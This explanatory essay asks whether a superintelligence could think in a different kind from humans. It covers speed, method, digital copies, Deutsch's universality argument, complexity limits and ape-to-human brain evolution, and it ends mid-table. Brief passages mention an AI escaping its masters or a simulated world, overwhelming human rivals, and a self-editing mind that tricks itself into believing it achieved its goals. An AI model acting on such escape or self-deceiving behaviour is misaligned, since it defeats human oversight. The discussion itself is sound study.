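The gap between a mathematician and a clerk who can follow written rules exactly but knows no mathematics is a difference in kind for finding proofs, but not for checking them. Given enough time, the clerk could check any fully detailed proof. Even at an hour a line, the 17 million lines of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude completed in 2026 would take about 8,500 working years, well within a millionfold allowance of time. The clerk could also eventually find a proof of any theorem that has one, by writing out every possible string of symbols in order of length and checking each. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols, working a million times as long would only allow the clerk to reach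 strings three or four symbols longer.

Real clerks also learn, so extra time would change the mind itself as well as give it longer to work, which makes the result much less certain. Srinivasa Ramanujan was a clerk in the accounts department of the port of Madras when he sent his theorems to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy in 1913. Most clerks lack his talent, but nobody knows what an ordinary one could do after a million years of study.

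A committee would find it even harder to beat a chess grandmaster. If a million average players vote on each move, their slips cancel out, but a combination that most of them overlook will lose the vote, however many players there are. They could instead divide up the search. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so if they examine every line, searching a million times as many positions lets them look only about four half-moves further ahead.

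A million people would play chess far better with good instructions. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, examined 200 million positions a second, or about 36 billion in three minutes. If a million people shared those positions and spent a minute on each, following the machine's rules by hand, they would play as well as it did, but each move would take about 25 days of continuous work. The skill, however, would have come from the IBM engineers who wrote the rules. A fair test has to make the lesser mind find its own method. A million people with a million years might well do so, since people did invent chess programs.

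The test works well when extra time or copies only multiply the same work, as with dogs or blind search, but badly when the lesser mind can learn or reorganise itself, as people can. Bostrom described in general terms the problems that a human crowd might still fail to solve. Their parts depend on one another in complicated ways, and nobody can check one step without the rest. He compared solving them to having an office full of hacks write Proust's novel.

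Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence resembles this test, because the machine has to outdo hundreds of thousands of years of expert labour. But they allow a superintelligence to consist of millions of instances, so a machine could qualify through numbers and good organisation, without any one instance differing in kind from a human expert.

### Speed and method

A faster mind completes every thinking task sooner by the same factor, whereas a better method can save almost no time on one task and turn another from impossible to easy.

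Suppose a panel has $n$ lamps and $n$ switches, and each switch flips a fixed set of lamps. To find which switches will turn every lamp off, one could try all $2^n$ combinations. One could also write the problem as simultaneous equations and solve them by elimination, the method taught in school, which uses one equation to remove one unknown from all the others and then repeats. Elimination takes about $n^3$ steps, because there are $n$ unknowns to remove, each removal may alter $n$ equations, and each equation has up to $n$ terms. The table assumes a computer that performs a billion steps a second and counts each combination as one step.

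| Lamps ($n$) | Trying all $2^n$ combinations | The same search, ten times faster | Elimination, $n^3$ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 1.1 seconds | 0.11 seconds | 27 microseconds |
| 60 | 37 years | 3.7 years | 0.2 milliseconds |
| 100 | 40 trillion years | 4 trillion years | 1 millisecond |

Each extra lamp doubles the length of the search, so a tenfold speed-up allows only about three more lamps in the same time, and a millionfold speed-up about 20. With 100 lamps, a computer a million times faster would still need 40 million years. A person who knew Gaussian elimination and did one step a second with a pencil would finish in 12 days.

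On a panel of nine lamps, the search takes 512 steps and elimination takes 729, so anyone who compared them only on small panels would wrongly conclude that elimination is the worse method.

The example also shows that a single figure for effective compute can mislead, because the extra computing power equivalent to discovering elimination depends on the size of the problem. To match elimination, the search would need a computer about five trillion times faster for 60 lamps, and about $10^{24}$ times faster for 100.

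Better methods have had effects like this in practice. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, cites a production planning benchmark on which performance improved 43 million-fold between 1988 and 2003. A calculation that took one minute in 2003 would have taken 82 years in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms for about 43,000, so the new algorithms alone would have cut 82 years to about 17 hours. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that giving brute-force search more computing power fails in almost every realistic domain, and that the breakthroughs in AI have come from ways of searching less. Bostrom had already suggested, in a short piece for Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), that better architectures and learning algorithms might matter more than processing power, though they are harder to predict.

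Not every problem has a shortcut. Genewein and colleagues say that the limits of practical computation would bind any superintelligence, but add that these limits often concern the worst case, and that approximate answers can take much less computation. People also don't always know which problems have shortcuts. Many computer scientists assumed that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time, until AI systems refuted that assumption in October 2026. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked Lean proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. A better mind would have the advantage on problems with shortcuts that people haven't found, and nobody can count those problems in advance.

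### What digital minds could do

Bostrom's three forms are easiest to apply when each mind has a fixed boundary, which software need not have. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows, and to copy, merge, enlarge or shrink parts of themselves to suit the problem. Whether to call the result one mind or many would then be partly arbitrary. Sotala systematically listed such advantages. *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, considers what they might mean for a company whose workers and managers are all AIs, though Patel is only 25% sure that his picture is roughly right.

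Copying digital minds would change which skills are scarce. Sotala notes that a person needs two or three decades of upbringing and education before doing productive work, while a copy of a digital mind needs only a computer. A company could train one outstanding digital engineer and then run a million copies, each with the original's judgement and unwritten know-how. Because the copies share the cost of training, it would make sense to give the original several doctorates and decades of case studies. The company could also copy whole teams that worked well together. The main limit would be computing power, and Patel expects companies to use most of it on decisions where a small improvement is worth billions.

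Management would change as well. Patel imagines copies of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replacing the company's 30,000 middle managers, reviewing every code change and answering every customer. Successful companies could copy themselves, which they can hardly do now because they consist of people. Patel takes this point from the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why the best corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market.

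Copies might also co-operate better than people do. In a large human group, each member's contribution barely affects the result, so everyone has a reason to leave the work to others. Sotala argues that copies with the same goal and no self-interest would avoid this problem without supervision. But a million copies of one mind would also share its blind spots. The reading guide on Bostrom's book attributes much of a group's value to its variety of knowledge and approaches, though a single fast system could try different approaches in turn. Patel thinks a company run as one mind would still need profits and losses to learn when it was wrong, and that its managers would know everything while its shareholders knew no more than they do now.

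Merging and shared memory would mainly change how knowledge spreads. Human experts teach their successors slowly, and much of what they know dies with them. In Sotala's account, one digital mind could master a skill and pass it to all the others as a module. Patel describes a central mind that sends out specialised copies and absorbs what they learn. This system is hard to place among Bostrom's forms because its copies work in parallel but share a single memory. Genewein and colleagues add that instances of the same model could directly share the small adjustments that each one's experience makes to its network.

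These gains may be smaller than they sound. Genewein and colleagues warn that an agent cannot always learn to act from a recording of another agent's experience, because the recording may not show what caused what. They also discuss the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep abstractions because they communicate so slowly. A machine that can transmit everything may never need to work out what matters. Patel similarly suggests in a footnote that AI companies might deliberately keep their internal messages short so that the senders have to compress information into insight. Current models are easy to copy but still poor at learning continually from experience, so copying is much closer to reality than merging.

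Self-editing has the clearest connection to quality. A digital mind could try a change on thousands of copies of itself, test them for a long time and delete the ones that got worse. Sotala's most ambitious example is a new mental module, a part of the mind specialised for one kind of information. The human visual system recognises a blue object as blue under yellow or red light, without conscious effort. Yudkowsky proposed a similar "codic cortex" for software, which would see at a glance that two differently written programs do the same thing, something programmers now work out by slow reasoning. Designing such modules could replace part of professional training, giving a mind a new sense for contracts or proteins without years of practice.

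A mind's ability to improve itself depends on how well it can understand its own workings. If intelligence is a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it, Sotala expects improvement to be slow. A mind that edits its own motives could also damage them, for example by making itself believe it had already achieved its goals.

### When quantity is enough

Companies, governments and universities are already more powerful than any individual, and Sotala reports an argument by Bach (2010) that AI would add to their power without making it a different kind of power. Sotala answers that organisations gain from extra members but cannot speed up work that has to happen in sequence. They also become less efficient as they grow, small groups can divert them from their goals, and they cannot design new mental modules for their members. Only the last of these limits clearly concerns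 the quality of thinking. An AI without the others would do the same kind of thinking with less delay and waste, though a critic can reasonably ask why the distinction matters if the quantitative gap is large enough.

The objection is largely right about power. Vinge's prisoner escapes by ordinary human thinking, but has far more time to think than the masters do. If Anyone Builds It cites the Spanish conquistadors, who dominated other peoples through advantages in technology and planning, although their brains were no different. A competitor that did a hundred years of competent engineering every month would overwhelm its rivals even if humans could understand all of its ideas.

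An increase in quantity can also make a mind qualitatively better. People can hold only about four or five items in mind at once. Sotala suggests that extra parallel computing power might work like a larger working memory, which would let a mind weigh more considerations together. A mind that could hold several hundred items might notice a relationship that people would never think to look for. It would differ from a human mind only in the size of its working memory, but it could still pass the test for a difference in kind on some problems.

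The difference between a faster mind and a better one still matters when thinking isn't the only thing that takes time. Suppose a research project takes ten years, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for experiments. An infinitely fast mind would still need five years. A better mind that thinks no faster than a person might finish sooner than that by seeing that one experiment could replace ten.

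The distinction between speed, numbers and quality also matters for forecasting. Twice as many chips can run about twice as many copies of a given mind, so analysts can estimate from hardware trends how an advantage in numbers will grow. Speed also depends heavily on hardware, though some computations are hard to divide among more chips. A better method can arrive without new hardware, and its value depends on problems that people may not yet have tried to solve.

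## Is there a level of understanding above the human one?

Schoolchildren can learn to solve simultaneous equations by elimination, although very few of them would have invented the method. Similarly, people might be able to follow a superhuman mind's discoveries once somebody explained them, even if they would never have made those discoveries themselves. Advocates of the universality argument think this must be so, because they believe that people can in principle understand anything that any mind can, and that better minds could differ from human ones only in speed and memory.

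### The universality argument

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. He proved that one such machine, given suitable instructions, can do the work of any other. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, apart from their limited memory. So is a person with a pencil, because Turing modelled his machine on a clerk who follows rules. The argument then runs:

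1. A person with enough paper and time can carry out any computation.
2. Whatever a mind does when it understands something is a computation.
3. Anyone who carries out that computation understands the same thing.
4. So people can understand whatever any mind can, except where the computation takes too many steps or too much memory.

Most versions leave step 3 unstated, although the conclusion depends on it.

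Damien Sullivan (1998) argued in *Re: The Singularity*, a message to a mailing list, that if a computer can emulate him, he can emulate the computer. He found the idea of an incomprehensible superintelligence slightly incoherent because, he said, its believers used Turing's theory to show that a machine could think, then assumed the machine would exceed what the theory allows. In the collection of comments that Hanson edited that year, Sullivan argued that a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs only in degree from one with 4 kilobytes, while any computer differs in kind from a wristwatch. He saw no reason to believe in minds that differ from human minds as a computer differs from a wristwatch, though he accepted that minds a thousand times faster might overwhelm humanity.

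Vinge compared people faced with superhuman minds to goldfish faced with people. Hanson replied in the same collection that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem to lack abstract thought. Even a very stupid computer program, he argued, can take in almost anything that someone explains in enough detail, because its language is general. On this account, the important difference between minds is whether they can think abstractly, and people already can. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this, but he still intuitively disagreed.

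The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, developed the argument furthest, in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. A forum post, *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, quotes his answer to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch answered that if brains merely lack speed or memory, pencils and computers can make up for that. If Rees meant that people would fail to understand however much computing power they had, Deutsch argued, then Rees was claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch considered equivalent to an appeal to the supernatural.

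In *David Deutsch*, an interview by Patel, the physicist argues that even if a superior mind had special hardware for some insights, a person who lacked that hardware could have an artificial version fitted. He reasons that any part of a brain affects the rest through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that computed the same signals would do the same job.

### Carrying out steps and understanding them

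Step 1 is nearly true. A commenter on a LessWrong post by DragonGod objected that nothing finite is a universal computer, because some programs are too big for it. Deutsch's defenders answer that people can make more memory whenever they need it. That is a good answer, but it applies equally to the cheapest computer chip. DragonGod, who defends a version of the universality argument, conceded that even an ant's brain is probably universal in Turing's sense, and added that the kind of universality that matters belongs to the learning software. This seems right, but it means the argument can no longer rely on Turing's theorem, which shows that certain hardware can run any program, and no theorem shows that the program people run can learn everything.

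Philosophers disagree about step 2, and the physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human mathematical insight is not a computation. But rejecting the step does little to support the expectation that AI will be incomprehensible to us, because a digital machine can only compute. If understanding requires more than computation, the machine would be worse at it than people are.

Step 3 is false as it stands. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who follows written rules for answering Chinese questions with Chinese symbols. His answers are perfect, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle meant to show that computers don't understand either. Many philosophers disagree, and they usually reply that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Even on that view, the man alone doesn't, which is enough to refute step 3. Likewise, a person who worked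 through a superintelligence's thoughts with pencil and paper might never understand them, even if the whole system did.

Mathematicians know a milder version of this. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a new graduate student in 1985 on a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser asked him to skip the details and give the intuition, and Fortnow had none to give. He really understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it.

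His experience shows that a person can check something without understanding it. It also gives some support to the universality argument's conclusion, because he did understand once he had a better explanation. Deutsch relies on explanations of this sort. He calls people "universal explainers" and does not claim that running a program is the same as understanding it.

That makes Deutsch's position harder both to refute and to prove. His argument against Rees moves from "people cannot explain this" to "nothing can explain this", which is a different claim. Chimpanzees will never grasp quantum theory, for example, but that doesn't make it supernatural. Deutsch would answer that chimpanzees don't explain anything, and that the ability to explain arrived in humans in a single jump, with no further level above it. But in the book he presents this only as a tentative assumption, because he knows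 of no plausible argument for separate levels.

### Where universality begins

If a sharp line separates universal minds from the rest, it should be possible to say which side a particular person is on. Another reader asked DragonGod whether the claim holds for someone with an IQ of 70, then 80, then 90, and at what score it suddenly becomes true. Someone just below the line could never understand some things, while extra points above it would only help people understand things faster. If universality instead comes in degrees, a mind could have more of it than the cleverest person.

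Patel raised a similar objection with Deutsch, citing a national literacy survey in which between 21% and 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level and couldn't do such things as add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, they lack knowledge and interest, and nothing in their hardware prevents them from learning. He said his own relatives, forced to emigrate, had quickly learned languages they never expected to speak. Patel then pointed to identical twins raised in separate families, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that parents might respond to some unmeasured trait that both twins share, and that this treatment might produce the similar scores.

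This explanation is strained, because unrelated families would have to notice the same unknown trait and respond to it in the same way. Deutsch could drop it, accept that some people are born with slower or smaller minds, and still insist that they could learn anything eventually. But then a person who would need four hundred years to learn quantum computing would also count as a universal explainer, and we could infer little from that label about what anyone will understand in a lifetime.

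### Explanations that are too long or too large

Sullivan offers to emulate the computer, but he would be far too slow to do it in his lifetime. Suppose the machine performs $10^{14}$ instructions per second, Moravec's estimate for a brain, and Sullivan performs one per second on paper. He would need about 3 million years to emulate one second of the machine's computation, and about 11 billion years to emulate an hour. Eight billion people who divided the work perfectly could finish the one second in three and a half hours, but none of them would know what the computation was about.

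People can usually understand a result without repeating the whole computation that produced it. Johannes Kepler calculated for years before he found that Mars moves in an ellipse, but a student can learn the result in an afternoon. A good explanation leaves out nearly all the work of discovery, so a superhuman mind might be able to explain in an hour something that took it the equivalent of a billion years of human thought to find.

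Not everything can be shortened in this way. In ordinary mathematics, no formula that a computer can evaluate gives an upper limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof based on the length of the theorem. If one did, a computer could settle whether any statement has a proof by calculating the limit and checking every possible proof up to that length. The work of Turing and the logician Alonzo Church implies that no program can do this. So some fairly short theorems have no proof that a person could read in a lifetime. A larger and faster mind could read some of the proofs that people can't, but others would be too long for it as well.

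Human working memory, which holds only four or five items, sets a different limit. DragonGod thinks that the only concepts beyond people are those too large for working memory, and that pen and paper or a laptop can overcome this limit. Paper works well when an explanation divides into parts, because a reader can master one part, name it and then treat it as a single item, as mathematicians do with lemmas. It works less well when every part depends on every other. Five items have 10 pairwise relationships, and 300 items have 44,850. These would all fit in a notebook, but the reader could still think about only a few at a time and might never notice the pattern they form.

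Nobody knows how much of the world has explanations of this second kind. The success of science suggests that much of it divides into manageable parts, but this evidence is biased because textbooks contain only the explanations that people have managed to find.

Deutsch distinguishes between failing to understand something and failing to predict it. Even if the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could evaluate, he told Patel, physicists could write it into their equations and study its properties. Some supposed examples of things humans can't understand are only things they can't predict. One of DragonGod's readers said that no person can work out the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence without AI, but biologists know what makes proteins fold. They just can't do the calculation unaided.

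The possibility that a better mind would have better concepts is harder to dismiss. In *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS*, his reply to Hanson's contributors, Yudkowsky (1998) argued that a mind with more processing power for some ability would perceive things in finer detail. He wrote that six billion people who together know a trillion words are no better off than a machine that has heard only a hundred words but has come up with the concept of a letter. The example is good, but it shows an advantage in discovery, since anyone can grasp what a letter is once somebody points it out. The universality argument concerns what people could understand after such help, and it does not imply that they would ever have thought of it themselves.

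Deutsch proposes that people keep up by using the same technology to speed up and enlarge their own minds. This might well work, but the enlarged mind would be the one that understood. A reader of the post about Deutsch's book imagined explaining to his kindergarten self how group theory, a branch of algebra, applies to semiconductors. The child could have learned to manipulate the symbols, but he wouldn't have known why he was doing it, and couldn't have worked it out again if he forgot. The reader thought an enlarged version of himself might likewise understand anything and still be unable to explain it to his present self.

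### Cognitive closure

Some philosophers think that people could never answer certain questions, however much time and paper they had. Colin McGinn introduced the term cognitive closure for this in 1989. A mind is cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never produce that theory. McGinn argued that some ordinary natural property of the brain explains consciousness, and that people are cognitively closed to the theory of how it does so. People observe consciousness through introspection, which doesn't show them the brain, and they find only cells and chemicals when they examine a brain. He thought that neither source could supply the concept that links consciousness to the brain.

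The linguist Noam Chomsky had drawn a related distinction in the 1970s between problems, which people have the mental equipment to solve, and mysteries, which they don't. He often pointed out that rats can learn many mazes but never one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction. He argued from biology that children learn a language quickly from little evidence because their minds are built to expect certain kinds of grammar, and that the same structure would make other kinds very hard to learn. Chomsky expected the human ability to form scientific theories to be similarly strong in some areas and therefore limited in others.

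The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that comparing human limits with those of animals leaves out language. A rat can't understand a question about prime numbers, whereas people can state the questions they supposedly can't answer. This weakens the analogy but doesn't refute it, because people may be able to state a question and still lack the concepts its answer requires.

Deutsch told Patel that he couldn't refute claims that consciousness is insoluble in principle, but that they are bad explanations because one can say "perhaps this is beyond us" about anything. By contrast, when mathematicians show that a proposition is undecidable, they give an argument for why it must be so. Deutsch is right that a claim of impossibility needs a reason. McGinn gives one, but he assumes that new concepts have to come from introspection or from perceiving the brain. Physicists have formed concepts,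 such as the quantum wave function, that resemble nothing we introspect or perceive in the brain.

The history of numbers illustrates both views. One of DragonGod's readers pointed out that a notation can be universal in the sense that it can express every whole number, yet have no way to write a half. People have repeatedly extended their notation, to fractions, real numbers and beyond, which suggests that human thought is open-ended. But somebody had to think of each extension, and nobody can list the ones humans haven't thought of.

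If a question really were beyond human understanding, clever researchers would presumably work on it for a long time and get nowhere. The same would happen if the answer were merely hard to find, so long failure is weak evidence that the question is beyond us.

### Limits on every mind

The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested in his contribution to Hanson's collection that some tasks may be too hard for any mind, and that these allow people to say something definite about a superintelligence without being able to follow its thoughts. He pointed out that people can discover the limits of a future technology long before anyone can build it. In 1982, for instance, physicists used only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state.

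Nielsen's example from computing was the problem Succinct Circuit Value. The input is a short description of a logic circuit, and the task is to find the circuit's output. A few lines of text can describe a circuit with more components than there are atoms on Earth. Any computation that takes exponentially many steps can be expressed as a circuit with a short description, and computer scientists have proved that some of these computations have no substantial shortcut. So no efficient method can solve the problem for every input. Nielsen added that this also holds for quantum computers, but the standard proof covers only ordinary computers that work without randomness.

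Vinge once suggested that after the Singularity, any goal would be attainable if people could state it and objectively measure success. In his reply to the collection, he agreed that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that are not attainable. He also didn't expect superhuman minds to work out first causes or calculate effectively with infinite numbers.

Proved limits of this kind tend to concern cases far removed from practice. In 1981, for example, researchers proved that for chess on boards of any size, the number of steps needed to decide who wins from a given position grows exponentially with the size of the board. This places no useful limit on how well a machine can play on the standard 64-square board.

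The limits that would matter more are mostly conjectures, and the best known is that P is not equal to NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve efficiently, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of those for which a computer can efficiently check a proposed solution. If the two classes were the same, and the method for solving NP problems were fast in practice, a machine could find a proof of reasonable length almost as easily as it could check one. Most computer scientists believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Nielsen noted in 1998 that almost none of the important questions of this type had been answered.

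### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Researchers therefore built much of the theory on assumptions. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem in which the input is a list of conditions on $n$ yes-or-no variables, each involving three of them, and the task is to decide whether any combination of values satisfies the whole list. Trying every combination takes $2^n$ steps. Cleverer methods had reduced this to roughly $1.31^n$, which is still exponential. According to the hypothesis, every method takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps, for some constant $c$ greater than zero. Under a stronger version, no method for more complicated conditions is much faster than trying every combination.

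In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions as strong as these, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. Ten years later, AI disproved both versions. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that one of the company's internal Claude models found the core algorithm on October 16, without human input, while writing 14 million tokens (word fragments). OpenAI found its own refutation independently and announced it ten days later. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the time that OpenAI's algorithm takes. Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, it is

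$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The $O$ allows for a constant multiplier. As $n$ grows, $\log\log n$ becomes small compared with $\sqrt{\log n}$, so the exponent eventually falls below $cn$ for every positive $c$, and the hypothesis is false.

The fraction that multiplies $n$ falls extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant ignored, it is 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.75 for 18 billion billion. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the paper's own settings to calculate when the algorithm begins to improve on exhaustive search. Even the faster version does so only for inputs with at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits, so it searches exhaustively on any input that fits into a computer's memory.

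The refutation therefore gives machines no new practical power so far, but it matters here because it affects the evidence for such limits. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) contains notes Gasarch wrote two years earlier, listing his reasons for believing several conjectures of this type. The first reason is always that many people have looked for a fast method and failed. He remarked that this is not mathematical evidence. It is evidence about human researchers, and a forecaster who uses it to predict the limits of a superhuman researcher assumes that such a researcher would fail too. For believing that P ≠ NP, Gasarch had a further reason that he found more compelling, though it is not a proof either. An efficient method for 3-SAT would immediately give one for every problem in NP.

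AI has also confirmed limits that researchers had assumed. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), they include a machine-checked proof of the unique games conjecture, another of the assumptions that Fortnow named in 2016. The proof implies that P equals NP if an efficient method can always find a set of points that touches every link in a network and is at most, say, 1.9 times the smallest possible size. The model solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received, and none of its results brought P versus NP closer to an answer.

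| Supposed limit | Status in December 2026 | What it means for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop | Proved in 1936 | Applies to any computer, however fast |
| Deciding who wins at chess on boards of any size takes exponential time | Proved in 1981 | Applies to ordinary computers, on large enough boards |
| No device can copy an unknown quantum state | Proved from quantum mechanics in 1982 | Applies as long as quantum mechanics is correct |
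| No efficient method always comes within 1.9 times the fewest points that touch every link | Proved in 2026 on the assumption that P is not NP | Applies only if P and NP differ |
| Some problems in NP have no efficient method | Conjecture | Unknown |
| 3-SAT takes exponential time | Refuted in October 2026 | None |

### Universal in principle, outclassed in practice

The aftermath of the refutation favours Deutsch. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali wrote the simpler proofs that appeared within days, and a month later Cook (2026) reported an even simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Human researchers had failed to find the result in 27 years, but they could understand it once it was found. This is only one case, and it comes from mathematics, where every step is explicit and anyone can examine it.

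In his reply to Hanson, Vinge imagined a superhuman mind whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's but whose intuition was extraordinarily good, because it drew on a huge amount of unconscious processing. People could talk to it and follow any reasons it could give. But often it might know only that an answer had come to it, just as a person can recognise a face without being able to say how.

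One of DragonGod's critics proposed a test in which time is not a limit. It asks whether a person could ever escape from a simulated world, given eternal youth, unlimited resources and a computer that contains all human knowledge. A superintelligence would find the way out after trying a few thousand obvious possibilities. The person may bring any number of companions, provided that none is cleverer than they are. Another reader admitted that he wouldn't work it out himself, and proposed to have a great many children and found a society. That could succeed, but only by producing different minds, some of them perhaps cleverer than his.

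A gap counts as a difference in kind if no practical amount of extra time or copies would close it. A strict believer in universality can say that the prisoner would escape eventually, and nobody can prove otherwise, but the escape could still take more time or copies than is practical. Similarly, the new 3-SAT algorithm eventually beats exhaustive search, but only on inputs too large for any computer to store. A quality superintelligence could therefore exist even if Deutsch is right about what people could understand in principle.

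Sullivan accepted much of this. He compared a person studying a superintelligence to an old 8086 processor trying to break the codes of a far newer chip that changes them every day. The old processor could eventually break each code, but by then the code would be out of date.

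## What the step from ape to human shows

Deutsch assumes that there is no level of understanding above the human one. Others expect another jump like the one that separated humans from apes. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor about six million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet only humans have built cities and spacecraft. If such a modest change led to such a large difference in ability, a further modest step beyond the human brain might lead to another.

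The argument depends on what caused the gulf between apes and humans. If better brains caused it directly, AI developers might repeat the effect by building better minds. But language may have caused most of it, by letting people accumulate knowledge over many generations. AI systems already learn from that knowledge, so they may not make a similar jump.

### Yudkowsky's reading of the fossil record

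Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that most of the difference between human and chimpanzee intelligence comes from how the brain works, which he calls its algorithms, rather than from its size. He puts the human brain at about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. But natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so he reasons that if our ancestors had needed only a larger brain, they would have become human much sooner.

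The ratio does count against one objection to superintelligence, which is that each equal step in intelligence requires many times more computing power than the last, so machines would soon run out of hardware. The step from *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, to modern humans did not take a hundredfold larger brain.

Yudkowsky also argues that extra thinking remained useful as brains improved. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation had let it do the same work on 19%. If more thinking had been of little use, our ancestors would have done best to use the saved energy elsewhere, such as in their immune systems. Their brains grew instead, so more thinking must have been worth the energy it used.

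He supports this with the mathematics of mutations. If a mutation raises its bearers' average number of surviving offspring by a fraction $s$, in a population of $N$, then

$$\text{chance of spreading to everyone} \approx 2s, \qquad \text{time to spread} \approx \frac{2 \ln N}{s} \text{ generations}.$$

In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading through the whole population, which takes about 875 generations. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. If each improvement to the brain had been worth much less than the one before, brain evolution would soon have become very slow. Yudkowsky sees no such slowdown in the fossils, since the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

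This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formulas concern offspring, not intelligence. When people compete mainly with one another, a slightly cleverer person may gain a lot, even if the difference would hardly matter for designing a machine. Yudkowsky acknowledges this. He also thinks selection for intelligence probably became stronger over time, so the apparent acceleration in brain growth need not mean improvements were getting easier.

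### A scaled-up primate brain

Counts of brain cells support the claim that the human brain has no unusual ingredients. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) describes how researchers break brain tissue down into a liquid suspension of cell nuclei, then sample and count them. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 11 times as large, while a rodent brain with ten times as many is about 35 times as large. By these rules, a brain of 1.5 kilograms should have 93 billion neurons in a primate but only 12 billion in a rodent. Herculano-Houzel's group found 86 billion in the human brain.

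In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), she estimates 28 billion neurons for the chimpanzee and 33 billion for the gorilla. She uses skull sizes to estimate 27 to 35 billion for *Australopithecus* and its close relatives, 62 billion for *Homo erectus*, and 76 to 90 billion for Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*. These are predictions from brain size, and even the human figure is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that estimates for humans range from 61 to 99 billion. That is 2.2 to 3.5 times her estimate for chimpanzees, which is still consistent with the rough factor of three.

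The larger brain may also have come from a small change. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that minor differences in gene regulation may have contributed to the increase in size by prolonging growth before birth.

But having three times as many neurons cannot by itself explain the gap in ability between humans and other apes. Herculano-Houzel points out that gorillas have about three times as many neurons as baboons, yet the gap between those two is nowhere near as large. She suggests that ability may grow much faster than the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, or that it may rise sharply once a brain passes some critical point. Either could be true, but the main evidence for both is the human case, which they are meant to explain.

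Elephants also complicate the link between neurons and intelligence. Herculano-Houzel had predicted that people have more neurons than any other animal, but Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion in an African elephant. Of these, 251 billion were in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?* gives 5.6 billion for the elephant's cerebral cortex, compared with Herculano-Houzel's 16 billion for the human one. The link therefore still holds if cortical neurons are the ones that matter. That is reasonable, but it shows how easily people can adjust a theory about brain size to fit neuron counts they already have.

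Human brains may have stopped growing for reasons unrelated to the value of thinking. Herculano-Houzel calculates that the brain uses about 516 kilocalories a day, and suggests that our ancestors could get enough energy for so many neurons only after they learned to cook. Large heads also make childbirth harder. Neither limit applies to a computer, so the size of the human brain is poor evidence about how well a larger mind could think.

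### Toddlers against apes

If people simply had more general intelligence than other apes, they should do better at every kind of mental task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. They chose that age because the children could already talk but had had no schooling. The apes lived in sanctuaries or care centres and had grown up in close contact with people. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks, ten about the physical world and six about other minds. The table gives the share of correct responses overall and on some of the tasks.

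| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Remembering where a reward is | 91% | 95% | 85% |
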